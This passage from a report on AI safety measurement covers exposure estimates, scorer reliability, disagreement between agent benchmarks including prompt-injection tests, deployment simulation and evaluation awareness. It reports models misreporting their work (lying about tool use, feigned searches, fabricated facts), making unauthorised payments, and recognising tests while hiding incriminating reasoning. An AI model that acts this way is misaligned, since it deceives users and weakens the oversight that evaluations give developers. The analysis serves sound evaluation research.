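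One repair needs no new experiments. A test set usually contains as many requests of each kind as its designers chose to write, whereas in real use some kinds are far more common than others. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests:

$$\text{exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Prevalence here means the share of all real requests that fall into a category. The result is the share of all requests that belong to the category and get past the model's refusals. Yu and colleagues took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests to chatbots. Both the models and the traffic are old by now, so the numbers serve only to show the method. These are the results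 for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Not refused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,201 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,504 |

Refusal rates for violence and sexual content look similar, but exposure to sexual content is almost ten times as high, mostly because people asked for it seven or eight times as often.

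A summary table in the paper swaps the refusal rates for violence and sexual content, so the printed results for both rows do not follow from the formula. Recomputing them from that table gives an exposure of about 1.5 × 10⁻³ for violence and 9.0 × 10⁻³ for sexual content. The appendix pairs the rates correctly, which gives 1.2 × 10⁻³ and 1.15 × 10⁻². Sexual content has much higher exposure in both cases.

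Yu and colleagues also write that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models, which is true within a category but not necessarily overall. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% of the test requests, and a small version of Llama 3 refused 70.9%. However, Llama refused more of the requests for sexual content (80.2% compared with 68.8%), which are by far the most common of the four categories in real use. Across all four categories, the requests that Opus failed to refuse would have made up about 2.0% of all traffic, compared with 1.4% for Llama. Someone choosing between the two by overall refusal rate would therefore have picked Opus, even though it had more exposure.

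The formula rests on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

- The model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test requests in the same category. Testers often write harder or blunter requests than ordinary users do, so the error could go either way.
- The two sources mean the same thing by a category. "Sexual content" in a benchmark built on regulations may be quite different from "sexual content" in chat logs, which is the sort of mismatch that worries Reynolds.
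- Every answer that isn't a refusal is a harmful one. AIR 2024 gives half marks to ambiguous answers, and its refusal rate leaves them out, so the formula counts them all as failures.
- People ask for the same things whatever the model does. In practice, some users give up after a refusal and others rephrase.

If a model refuses 84.8% of requests and each attempt is independent, a person who tries five phrasings of a request has a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, but a refusal rate per request can still give a misleading idea of how many people get what they want.

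Even if all the assumptions held, the formula would estimate exposure, not harm, because it stops at step 2 of the path. It counts the answers people receive but doesn't measure whether they believe them, what they do next, or whether they would have found the same thing elsewhere. In the table, sexual content has about a thousand times the exposure of self-harm, but few people would conclude that it does a thousand times the damage. Yu and colleagues add that harm may not rise in proportion to exposure even within one category, since twice as many answers about extremism could do much more than twice the harm if the ideas spread from person to person.

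### Equal scores and unequal burdens

Yu and colleagues extended the method to more recent models and added their own test, about American teenagers' mental health. They wrote scenarios in which a teenager discloses a problem openly, hints at it, presents it as role-play or reveals it gradually. A language model graded the replies on five counselling skills, such as building trust. Its grades matched an expert's exactly on 77% of 30 sampled items, so scorer error is a concern here too.

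To estimate exposure, they started from a figure of 5.4 million US teenagers who have used generative AI for mental-health advice. They multiplied it by an assumed number of conversations a month, each company's share of users, and how common each problem is among teenagers. Finally, they weighted the exposure by the severity of the scenario and by how far the replies fell short, and called the result a burden. For suicide attempts that led to injury, they report:

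| Model | Assumed share of users | Replies rated below "good" | Conversations a month | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (ChatGPT) | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 |

The ChatGPT and Claude models had the same proportion of replies below "good", yet the estimated burden was about 14 times as high for ChatGPT's model. A hasty reader might conclude that Claude is the safer choice for a teenager. The table points the other way, if anything. ChatGPT's assumed share of users is about 20 times Claude's, which more than accounts for the gap. Dividing the burden by the number of conversations gives about 0.34 for ChatGPT's model and 0.52 for Claude's. (The Gemini row contains an error somewhere, since 14,000 conversations would require a share of about 18%, not 10%.)

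The total and the rate per conversation suit different decisions. A regulator with time to inspect one company should probably look at the total, since a small improvement to ChatGPT would reach far more teenagers than a large improvement to Claude. A parent choosing a chatbot should look at the rate per conversation, though a difference this small could easily come from the grader or the choice of scenarios.

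The inputs are also weaker than they look in the table. The calculation assumes the same number of conversations a month for all three companies' users. It takes the frequency of each problem from the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which asks American high-school students about their lives, not their chats. A teenager who has attempted suicide may talk about it with a chatbot every night or never mention it. Yu and colleagues state that the burden is neither a probability of harm nor a count of teenagers harmed.

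### Following the path to a loss

In another example, Yu and colleagues carry the arithmetic all the way to an outcome, although the outcome is money. They imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users and ask how much it would pay each year because its model reproduced copyrighted text. This is known as a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that aims only to get the number of zeros right. They multiply five numbers:

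| Step on the path | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a year | 3.65 million | 1,000 users making ten requests a day |
| Share that are jailbreak attempts | 1% | WildChat |
| Share of those that succeed | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo's result on the copyright part of HarmBench |
| Share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% | US copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices |
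| Typical award | $31,591 | 202 awards in US cases, 2011 to 2020 |

Multiplying the five numbers gives about $14,000 a year, which is then rounded to $10,000. Only one of the numbers comes from the benchmark, and the others are mostly proxies. For instance, the 1% covers jailbreak attempts of every kind because nobody knows how many concern copyright, and the lawsuit rate comes from disputes that mostly did not involve chatbots.

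The $31,591 award is also the wrong figure for this calculation. It is the middle of the distribution on a logarithmic scale, but an expected loss depends on the average, which a few enormous awards pull up. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the average is about 13 times as high, and the expected liability rises to roughly $180,000 a year.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge an objection from Dobbe, a system safety researcher, who argues that AI failures come from complicated interactions between people, institutions and software, so multiplying the probabilities of separate steps may give false assurance. They reply that engineers in nuclear power and aviation face the same difficulty but still use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the biggest contributors to a risk.

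The reply is reasonable as long as nobody treats the product as a forecast. In the copyright example, halving the model's failure rate would cut the $14,000 estimate by about $7,000, while using the average award instead of the typical one would add more than $160,000. Work to improve this estimate should therefore start with what happens after the model answers, before turning to the safety test.

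## Checking that the score measures what the model does

The estimates of exposure and liability all start from a refusal rate or an attack success rate, so an error in that rate carries into the estimates. Errors can also hide a link between safety scores and real harm. If the scores are mostly noise, comparing them with injury records will show little connection even if safer models do cause less harm.

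### Reliability and construct validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result when nothing relevant has changed. It has construct validity if it captures the quality it is meant to measure. A blood-pressure cuff that is too small for the patient's arm can be reliable without being valid, because it reads too high every time.

A safety score should change little when evaluators switch between reasonable scorers or sets of prompts. If it changes a lot, it reflects the test as much as the model.

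A standard formula from psychology shows how much an unreliable score weakens a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}}$$

Each R is a reliability between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (no noise). Suppose a safety score has a reliability of 0.25 and researchers count injuries without error. Even if injuries depended entirely on the quality the score is meant to measure, the observed correlation would be only 0.5. A weak correlation with harm can therefore mean either that refusals don't prevent injuries or that the test is a poor measure of refusals.

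### Swapping the scorer and the prompts

The most direct check is to change one part of the test and keep the rest fixed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, did this with five popular benchmarks, each with its own prompts and scorer. All five take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, which gives some reason to expect them to agree. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested 13 openly available models and graded the answers to every set of prompts with every scorer, for 25 combinations of prompts and scorer. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers graded that same answer, so random variation in the answers can't explain the differences between scorers.

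Here are the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions (its own) | Any sort of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance graded 4 or 5 out of 5 | About 29% |
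| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer gave nearly every response a bad mark, whichever prompts it graded, so it is almost useless for telling models apart. The other scorers differ mainly in how much evidence of harm they require, and each is defensible. For example, if a model explains how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, some scorers penalise any real explanation, while others penalise only steps that someone could follow.

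Changing the scorer generally moved the results more than changing the prompts. The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across sets of prompts. But scorers mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive given our small sample". Both variations are large, which matters more than which one is larger.

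Some prompts are easier to score than others. Scorers agreed most on the StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench prompts, whose designers chose requests with specific answers or behaviours that a model could carry out in text. They agreed least on HarmEval's prompts, which its designers chose for their high toxicity scores from Perspective API. A rude request isn't necessarily dangerous, and it may not have a clearly safe or unsafe answer.

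Researchers can also check a scorer against human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often did little better than chance on answers to adversarial prompts. But the sample contained only answers that another automated judge had flagged, which probably made the task harder than usual.

The format of a question also affects the safety score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested models on the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Removing the options raised the score by 4.8 percentage points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so part of the gap may come from the change in scoring method. Gringras also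 regraded some answers with a list of refusal phrases instead of a language model. Using the list would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

### Comparing rankings

Using the same scorer for an old model and a new one partly avoids these problems. If the scorer is 10 points too harsh on both, the difference between their scores is still correct. This doesn't help when scorers disagree about which model is safer, so researchers also need to compare the scorers' rankings.

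Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their 13 models under each combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. The rankings hardly changed at the extremes. A version of Google's Gemma was always among the three safest, and two models modified to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe. The middle was much less stable. A model adapted for finance moved across nine places, and two others, one adapted for medicine and one for finance, each moved across six. Almost any test will identify a model that never refuses, but buyers are more likely to be choosing between models that are fairly close together, where the choice of benchmark can change which one ranks as safer.

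The same study also checked construct validity, with a method that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske published in 1959. If "privacy" is a real and distinct quality, two benchmarks' privacy scores should rank models in much the same order. They should agree better than one benchmark's privacy score agrees with its own scores for fraud or malware. Otherwise the score may reflect the benchmark more than the kind of harm. Six of the ten categories show the range of results (1 would mean identical rankings):

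| Category of harm | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm passed. All but fraud passed by less than 0.01, which means very little with 13 models, and three other categories failed by less than 0.03. The clearer division is between those seven categories and the last three in the table, where benchmarks meant to test the same thing ranked models quite differently. Even the high correlations may overstate how well the benchmarks agree, because models modified to stop refusing tend to score badly in every category.

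Benchmarks for agents, models that can use tools and take actions, agree even less. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested twelve models on four of them. AgentHarm consists of harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In ODCV-Bench, the agent is under pressure to meet a target and can do so by breaking rules.

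They measured agreement with Kendall's W:

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Here m is the number of rankings, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical. If they are unrelated, W averages 1/m, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks. For the eleven models with complete data, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so there was no sign of agreement.

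This value of W is a little fragile because InjecAgent barely ranked the models. Ten of the eleven scored 0% on it and the other scored 2%. Recomputing W from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19, which is still below the chance average. The other three benchmarks also show no agreement when InjecAgent is dropped.

Individual models also scored very differently on AgentHarm and AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 had the worst score of the eleven models on AgentHarm (74% unsafe) and the best on AgentDojo (40% unsafe). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6% unsafe on AgentHarm and 100% unsafe on AgentDojo.

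Low agreement doesn't prove that any of these benchmarks is bad. Doctors need to measure both blood pressure and cholesterol, even though the two rank patients differently. Similarly, an agent that refuses to commit fraud may still be easy to trick with a hidden instruction. Li and colleagues consider it plausible that the four benchmarks measure independent kinds of safety. If so, each could be a good surrogate for a different harm, but it would be a mistake to use any one of them as a measure of safety in general.

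This defence works less well when two benchmarks are supposed to test the same risk. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had attack success rates of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent, although both test prompt injection. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% to capable models following every instruction they receive, including hidden ones, but models that did this should also have failed on InjecAgent. The two benchmarks may use attacks that work in different ways, or one of the set-ups may be faulty.

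*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentHarm with a separate jailbreak test built from StrongREJECT prompts. After adjustment for the models' general knowledge, the rank correlation between scores on the two tests was 0.72 across 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). The tests use different tasks and grading, so willingness to help with harmful requests is probably a real trait that more than one test can detect. However, the interval is wide, and the correlation doesn't show how the models behave with ordinary users.

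The study also shows how small samples can mislead. Across all 18 models, performance on AgentHarm had almost no correlation with performance at recognising harmless behaviour (0.02). Among the first seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between caution and judgement. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

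### How reliable is a combined score?

Averaging several benchmarks should cancel out some of their quirks. Gringras estimated how well this works for a combination of four benchmarks and four ways of running a model: directly, or inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. The estimate is a generalizability coefficient:

$$G = \frac{\text{variance between models}}{\text{variance between models} + \text{error variance}}$$

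The variance between models comes from differences that would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The error variance comes from models doing well or badly on the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the study. The estimate of G was low, at 0.251, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, or from worthless to very good. Even if the outcome were measured perfectly, the score's correlation with it could be at most about 0.5 at the central estimate. Across the interval, that maximum ranges from 0 to 0.94.

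The interval is so wide mainly because only five models had complete data. The estimate rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falls to zero if Gringras restores data that the main analysis excluded. Using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient to an estimated 0.51. The four benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal, so the coefficient doesn't directly apply to tests of dangerous requests. Gringras concludes that nobody should use one combined score to decide whether to release a model, which seems right, since the data can't show whether such a score is any good.

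### Testing a policy that needs no judgement

A useful test of any metric is to work out what a model could score without making any distinctions at all. R-Judge, another benchmark for agents, contains 571 records of agents' behaviour, and the model being tested has to decide which ones are unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

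$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a model answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, which we can call π. Substituting these values gives:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe (π = 0.527), so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 of 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 real models they tested scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records as safe, more than any other model in the study, but its F1 was 0.702, barely above 0.690.

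Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on unsafe and safe records, avoids this problem. A model that always answers "unsafe" gets all of the unsafe records right and none of the safe ones, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

When testers report only refusal rates or toxicity scores, a useless model can look good. A chatbot that replied "Have a nice day" to every message, for example, would get an excellent toxicity score. AgentHarm can also reward incompetence. It measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues ran on three benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, but this small model recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. Some of its apparent safety on AgentHarm may be incompetence, which a better tool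 or a more persistent criminal could overcome.

### Separating safety from general capability

Another possibility is that a safety score simply measures how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) brought this question to prominence in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They first collected the results of a few dozen models on capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these results on which the models differed most. For chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by that number and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

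Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. MT-Bench, which developers used as a test of alignment with human preferences, correlated with capability at 0.79. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so by this measure MT-Bench was a capability test. The models in the study are now very old, but anyone can repeat the check on current ones with few resources.

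More recent results suggest that how closely a safety score tracks general knowledge depends on the metric. Wang and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had a correlation of 0.76 with F1 on R-Judge but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model correctly cleared. A combination of MMLU and a harder science test had a correlation of 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks in the original group of models and 0.34 in a larger group. Refusing a jailbreak therefore seems to depend on much more than general knowledge.

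A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out, since random numbers would also have no correlation with capability. A benchmark with a high correlation could still be a surrogate for harm. For example, a more knowledgeable model may give fewer wrong answers about medicines, and its users may be healthier as a result. That fall in harm would be real, even though it came from the model's greater knowledge rather than the company's safety work.

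Refusal rates for misuse are harder to interpret, because a more capable model may refuse harmful requests more often but also give much better help when it fails to refuse. If it fails half as often but its help is three times as dangerous, the expected harm rises by half. A fair comparison of refusal rates therefore needs models of similar capability, or a separate measure of uplift.

### When the measuring instrument changes

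Toxicity researchers had a different problem, because so many of them relied on one scorer they did not control. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Some used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. It was free, fast and easy to use, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Once major test suites had adopted it, researchers had another reason to keep using it, since their results would be comparable with other researchers' results.

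But the results were comparable only if the scorer stayed the same, and Jigsaw retrained it without assigning version numbers that researchers could cite or return to. Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain it, because slurs and coded insults change. It announced updates in an online group, but said it could not announce all of them there.

A 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues, which Hartmann and colleagues describe, used a later version of the service to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of prompts for testing whether models produce toxic text. The prompts had not changed, but about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks. A developer who compared a new model's score with an old model's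 published score could have mistaken Jigsaw's update for an improvement in safety.

The service also had validity problems. Under Jigsaw's public definition, a toxic comment had to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, but annotators could label a comment toxic if it met either condition. The service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that the published documentation did not mention. This may not matter much for a short comment, but a chatbot's answer can run to several thousand characters, and an insult after the cutoff would have had no effect on the score.

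Performance also varied between languages and kinds of text. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. When other researchers tested the service on tweets by members of the US Congress, its best F1 for detecting incivility, judged against human labels, was 0.33. Jigsaw designed the service to measure something slightly different from incivility, so this result is more a criticism of researchers who equated the two than of the service. A scorer that misses much of the toxic text in some languages is a poor way to tell whether any harm from that text is falling.

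Hartmann and colleagues caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, including its own bias tests. Closed competitors may be worse. The researchers did not test any possible replacements.

Perspective API's closure notice cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no direct help with moving to another one. The obvious replacements have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model name researchers use always points to the latest version, so it too can change without warning. Llama Guard, a downloadable classifier, lets testers write their own definition of unsafe text, which is an advantage only if they publish the definition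 and keep it fixed.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's toxicity scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so anyone who builds a new scorer can run it on the same texts and see how its scores differ from Perspective's. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which researchers have to fetch from the original datasets. Some social media posts may already have disappeared.

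## Checking that test results predict behaviour in real use

Even an accurate scorer that never changed would measure only a model's answers to the test's prompts under the test's conditions. Once the model is released, people ask it other things, in longer conversations, with different system prompts and tools.

### Why a sound score can mispredict

OpenAI builds its main test of disallowed content, the "challenging prompts", from earlier models' failures, so improvement on it can differ greatly from improvement in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for successive versions of GPT-5. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the share of hateful answers on the test fell nearly eightfold, from 15.9% to 2.1%. In real ChatGPT conversations it fell by only about half, from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000 replies.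 For help with violent crime, failures rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the test between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use.

Tests that check a single reply can also miss problems that develop slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes mental health tests in which a simulated user continues the conversation and a grader checks every reply. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, though, so these tests don't show how often problems occur in ordinary conversations.

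Test results also depend on the instructions a model is given. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces, with and without a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval. It reports that without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Astra did better both times, but Sol's rate fell from more than five times Astra's to less than three times.

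Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which reduces several of these problems by testing a new model on conversations that people had with the old one. It has five steps:

1. **Sample.** Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
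2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. **Grade and freeze.** A grader model with fixed instructions labels the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast, and the researchers record it.
5. **Compare.** After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies.

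Conventional safety tests usually lack the fifth step, which turns a score into a prediction that can fail.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.4 without knowing the outcome, but those for earlier models were retrospective.

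The forecasts were blind in the sense that the team couldn't adjust them to fit the results, but the team didn't finish them before GPT-5.4's release. It registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, around the time of the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing their forecasts with. They corrected both, although each correction made their method look worse.

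### How good the forecasts were

The study measures error as a ratio, so that overestimates and underestimates count equally:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}}, \frac{\text{actual}}{\text{forecast}}\right)$$

If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5×. This was also the median error across all the forecasts, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000:

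| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
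| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate rose or fell in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

This is a real advantage, but some details weaken it. Only four of the 13 changes come from the blind forecast, where simulation got all four right and the challenging prompts got two. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0%, so the test could not predict a rise or a fall. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

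Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts. This makes the simulation look more useful than it is, because misbehaviour that was common in one model tended to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation recomputed from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes the same rates as GPT-5.2.

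The study's main registered test made the same comparison more formally. It scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{NLL}(p) = -\left[K \ln p + (N - K)\ln(1 - p)\right]$$

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies in the sample and K is the number the grader marked as bad. A lower score is better because it means the forecast gave the actual result a higher probability. The simulation scored better than the old rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p-value = 0.66).

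A few kinds of deception largely determine that average. Simulation predicted lying about tools much better than the old rate did, but predicted fabricated facts much worse. Excluding only fabricated facts would put simulation ahead overall. For the 11 kinds of disallowed content, which are closest to what a refusal rate measures, the two methods are almost exactly tied when the published differences are added up.

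Williams and colleagues point out that in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5×, simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rate more accurately than GPT-5.2's rate did. But before release, a developer knows only which changes the simulation predicts, not which will happen. The simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5× from GPT-5.2's actual rate in eight categories, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them.

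The method can still be useful. When little changes between releases, it is hard to beat a forecast that the new model will behave like the last one. Simulation should help most when a new model behaves very differently from the last, and four releases from one series provide few such cases.

In 6 of 9 categories, the blind forecast also did better than rates estimated from the challenging prompts (p = 0.047). To get those rates, the researchers had to fit a line to results from just three earlier models. They do not treat this comparison as confirmatory, because they made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes.

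### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. The researchers also applied their automated audit to a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced this behaviour, and found that the audit would have caught the problem before release. A method can apparently discover a problem without accurately estimating how common it will be.

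To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. In a perfect simulation, the replayed replies would go wrong as often as the real ones, but they didn't. This mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the biggest error would have been about 2.5×. One likely cause, since fixed, is that OpenAI didn't generate the simulated replies with the same software that runs ChatGPT.

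Tool use is harder to reproduce in a test, because a web search returns different pages a month later and a coding agent may depend on files that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For coding work inside OpenAI, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge model pairs of real and imitation sessions and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the judge mistook the imitation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

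Behaviour in real use also changes over time. In a typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did between successive models, partly because OpenAI kept updating the system prompt. Recent conversations may therefore give better forecasts than a large sample from several months.

The actual rate of disallowed content was higher than forecast in eight of the 11 categories, and three times the forecast for emotional reliance. OpenAI had expected real rates to be lower than forecast when it published its first forecasts in March, because those forecasts left out its other safeguards.

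### Models that recognise a test

If a model can detect when it is being tested (evaluation awareness), its refusal rate could be worthless as a predictor of behaviour in real use. A model that refused harmful requests whenever they looked like part of a test, and complied otherwise, would get an excellent score and be dangerous in use.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Finally, they looked for reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor the model.

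| Source of the transcript | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| A mathematics contest | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The copies recognised between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from each conventional test in the study as tests. They relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations they mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

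Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing it unprompted, as the mathematics results show, and neither proves that the model changed its behaviour. The conventional tests in the comparison were mainly about coding, mathematics, cheating and deception, so they don't show how often models recognise tests that use harmful requests. OpenAI takes many of its safety tests from real conversations, so those tests are probably harder to recognise.

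The problem is worse with newer models. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's use on 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, and its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. Astra had 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. After OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had shown awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer, so expressed awareness doesn't explain its better result. Awareness that Astra didn't express could still explain it, because Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

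Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of test runs at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

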